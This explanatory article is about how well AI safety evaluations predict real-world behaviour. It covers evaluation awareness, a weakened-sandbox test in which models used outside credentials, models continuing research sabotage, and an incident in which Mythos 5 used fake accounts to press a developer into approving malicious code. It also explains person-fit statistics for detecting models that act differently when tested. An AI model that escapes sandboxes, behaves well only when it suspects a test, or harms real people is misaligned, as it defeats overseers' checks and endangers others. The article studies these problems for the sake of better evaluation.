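The paper's detection floor for new kinds of misbehaviour, based on the audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations after release, is about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000 answers. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would find anything that occurred at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one. A behaviour at the floor would occur 20 times on average, and rarely fewer than ten.

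The floor depends on the sample size. By the same calculation, a simulation of 200,000 conversations has a floor of about 1 in 10,000. The assumption about the audit is also largely untested. The only new misbehaviour found in these releases was calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, and the evidence that a simulation would have caught it before release is retrospective.

For known kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 answers would contain one case on average, which is too few to tell two models apart.

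Williams and colleagues still want targeted tests for tail risks, because a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. They suggest a kind of importance sampling for such failures, and extreme-value forecasts are another option (see "Failures too rare to count" for both). But a new model may have an ability that no request in the old conversations uses, and neither method can make up for that.

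A targeted test can also start from a situation that ordinary use rarely produces. UK AISI found that none of the models it tested sabotaged research unprompted. When it gave models work in which sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. The first test, on which every model scored zero, did not show this difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

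### Models that recognise a test

Realistic situations also make a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from real use or an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, but 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of the difference.

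A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. A separate check searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. These occurred in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own).

These results are encouraging, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue from another model's answers, and might detect that they are not its own.

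Newer models seem to consider very often that they might be in a test. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The thought may not have changed its behaviour in all those cases, but only the other 4% show how the model behaves without it, and those cases may be unusual in other ways.

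Other evidence suggests that the thought of being tested does sometimes affect behaviour. Anthropic checked for this in its automated behaviour tests, using tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results from the company's system card. Awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. These percentages can't be compared directly with UK AISI's 96%, which counts any consideration of a test and comes from different tasks.

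The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that awareness of being tested has on behaviour. This is a serious gap when comparing two models. If awareness made both models more cautious by the same amount, models with equal test scores could still behave alike in real use, but equal effects are less likely if one model is aware more often than the other.

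Awareness of being tested may also be most common in high-stakes situations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy. Dramatic, high-stakes scenarios may look like tests, so two models' behaviour on everyday test items may carry over to real use better than their behaviour on high-stakes ones.

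### A near-tie in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic also tested whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and recorded how often each model used files or credentials from outside. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026).

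The results strongly suggest that both newer models do this far less often than Mythos 5 in tests of this kind. They are weaker evidence that the two newer models do it equally often. If each model had faced 1,000 independent scenarios, the 95% interval for the difference between their rates would extend about 1.5 percentage points either way, nearly half of either model's rate.

Whether the tie would hold in real use depends on how much the low rates are due to models recognising the test. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of scenarios and never leaves the sandbox in those scenarios. If its overall rate is r, its rate in the other scenarios is r / (1 − s). That rate would be 3.3% / 0.5, or 6.6%, for Opus 5.5 (with s = 50%) and 3.1% / 0.04, or about 78%, for Mythos 5.2 (with s = 96%).

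This is an extreme case, and the 96% comes from UK AISI's tests, not from the sandbox. If suspicion has no effect, both models' rates are still about 3% when they don't suspect a test. The overall rates alone don't show which case holds. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

In July 2026, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later investigations, but XenoSpectrum's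 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

The incident also shows that a model isn't always more careful when it believes it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

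A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think the situation isn't real. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can harm them. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test should be interpreted more cautiously, because it may show only how the model acts when it thinks it is being watched.

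### Patterns that do not fit the score

Psychometricians have long looked for test-takers who cheat or answer carelessly. Person-fit statistics help by flagging patterns of passes and failures that are improbable for someone of the estimated ability. A common one, l_z, starts from the log-probability of the model's results:

l = Σⱼ [xⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

Here xⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and Pⱼ is the chance of a pass that the IRT model predicts. The analyst then subtracts the value expected at that ability and divides by its standard deviation:

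l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

A very negative l_z means that the results are more surprising than expected. Suppose a test has five easy items, each with a 0.9 probability of being passed, and five hard ones, each with a probability of 0.1. Model A passes all the easy items and fails all the hard ones. Model B fails two easy items and passes two hard ones. Both score 50%, and under the Rasch model they have the same estimated ability. The expected value of l is −3.25 and its standard deviation is 2.08. For A, l is −1.05 and l_z is 1.1. For B, l is −9.84 and l_z is −3.2. A model that fits the formula would fail easy items or pass hard ones four or more times in total only about 1% of the time.

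Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether this statistic can detect models that behave differently under evaluation. They used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models were told to be cautious on every item, some only in the harm category where they were weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The items were 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. The researchers set the cutoff so that the test would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

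| Where the model became more cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category only | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Items with the trigger phrase only | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The l_z statistic caught most selective changes because they made some results inconsistent with the rest. It missed most uniform changes because a model that becomes more cautious throughout the test produces nearly the same pattern of results as one that really is more cautious. If two models tie on a safety test, a normal l_z can help rule out selective caution in one of them, but not caution across the whole test.

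A flag doesn't prove that a model is deceptive. If 5% of models behaved selectively, and a test caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, then out of 1,000 models it would flag 45 selective ones and 95 ordinary ones, so only about a third of the flags would be correct. Inconsistent behaviour can also come from separate traits, as when a model refuses violent requests but readily reproduces copyrighted text.

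Comparing a model's current ability with an earlier estimate catches more of the uniform changes. This comparison flagged 84% of them, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. But the comparison needs an estimate made when the model was behaving normally, and no such estimate exists for a new model that has recognised every test so far.

All these detection rates come from models prompted to change their behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to do so, and they warn that a scheming model might vary its answers in ways that are harder to catch. To detect uniform caution in a new model, an evaluator would have to compare its test results with its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test, either in a realistic simulation or in monitored use after release.
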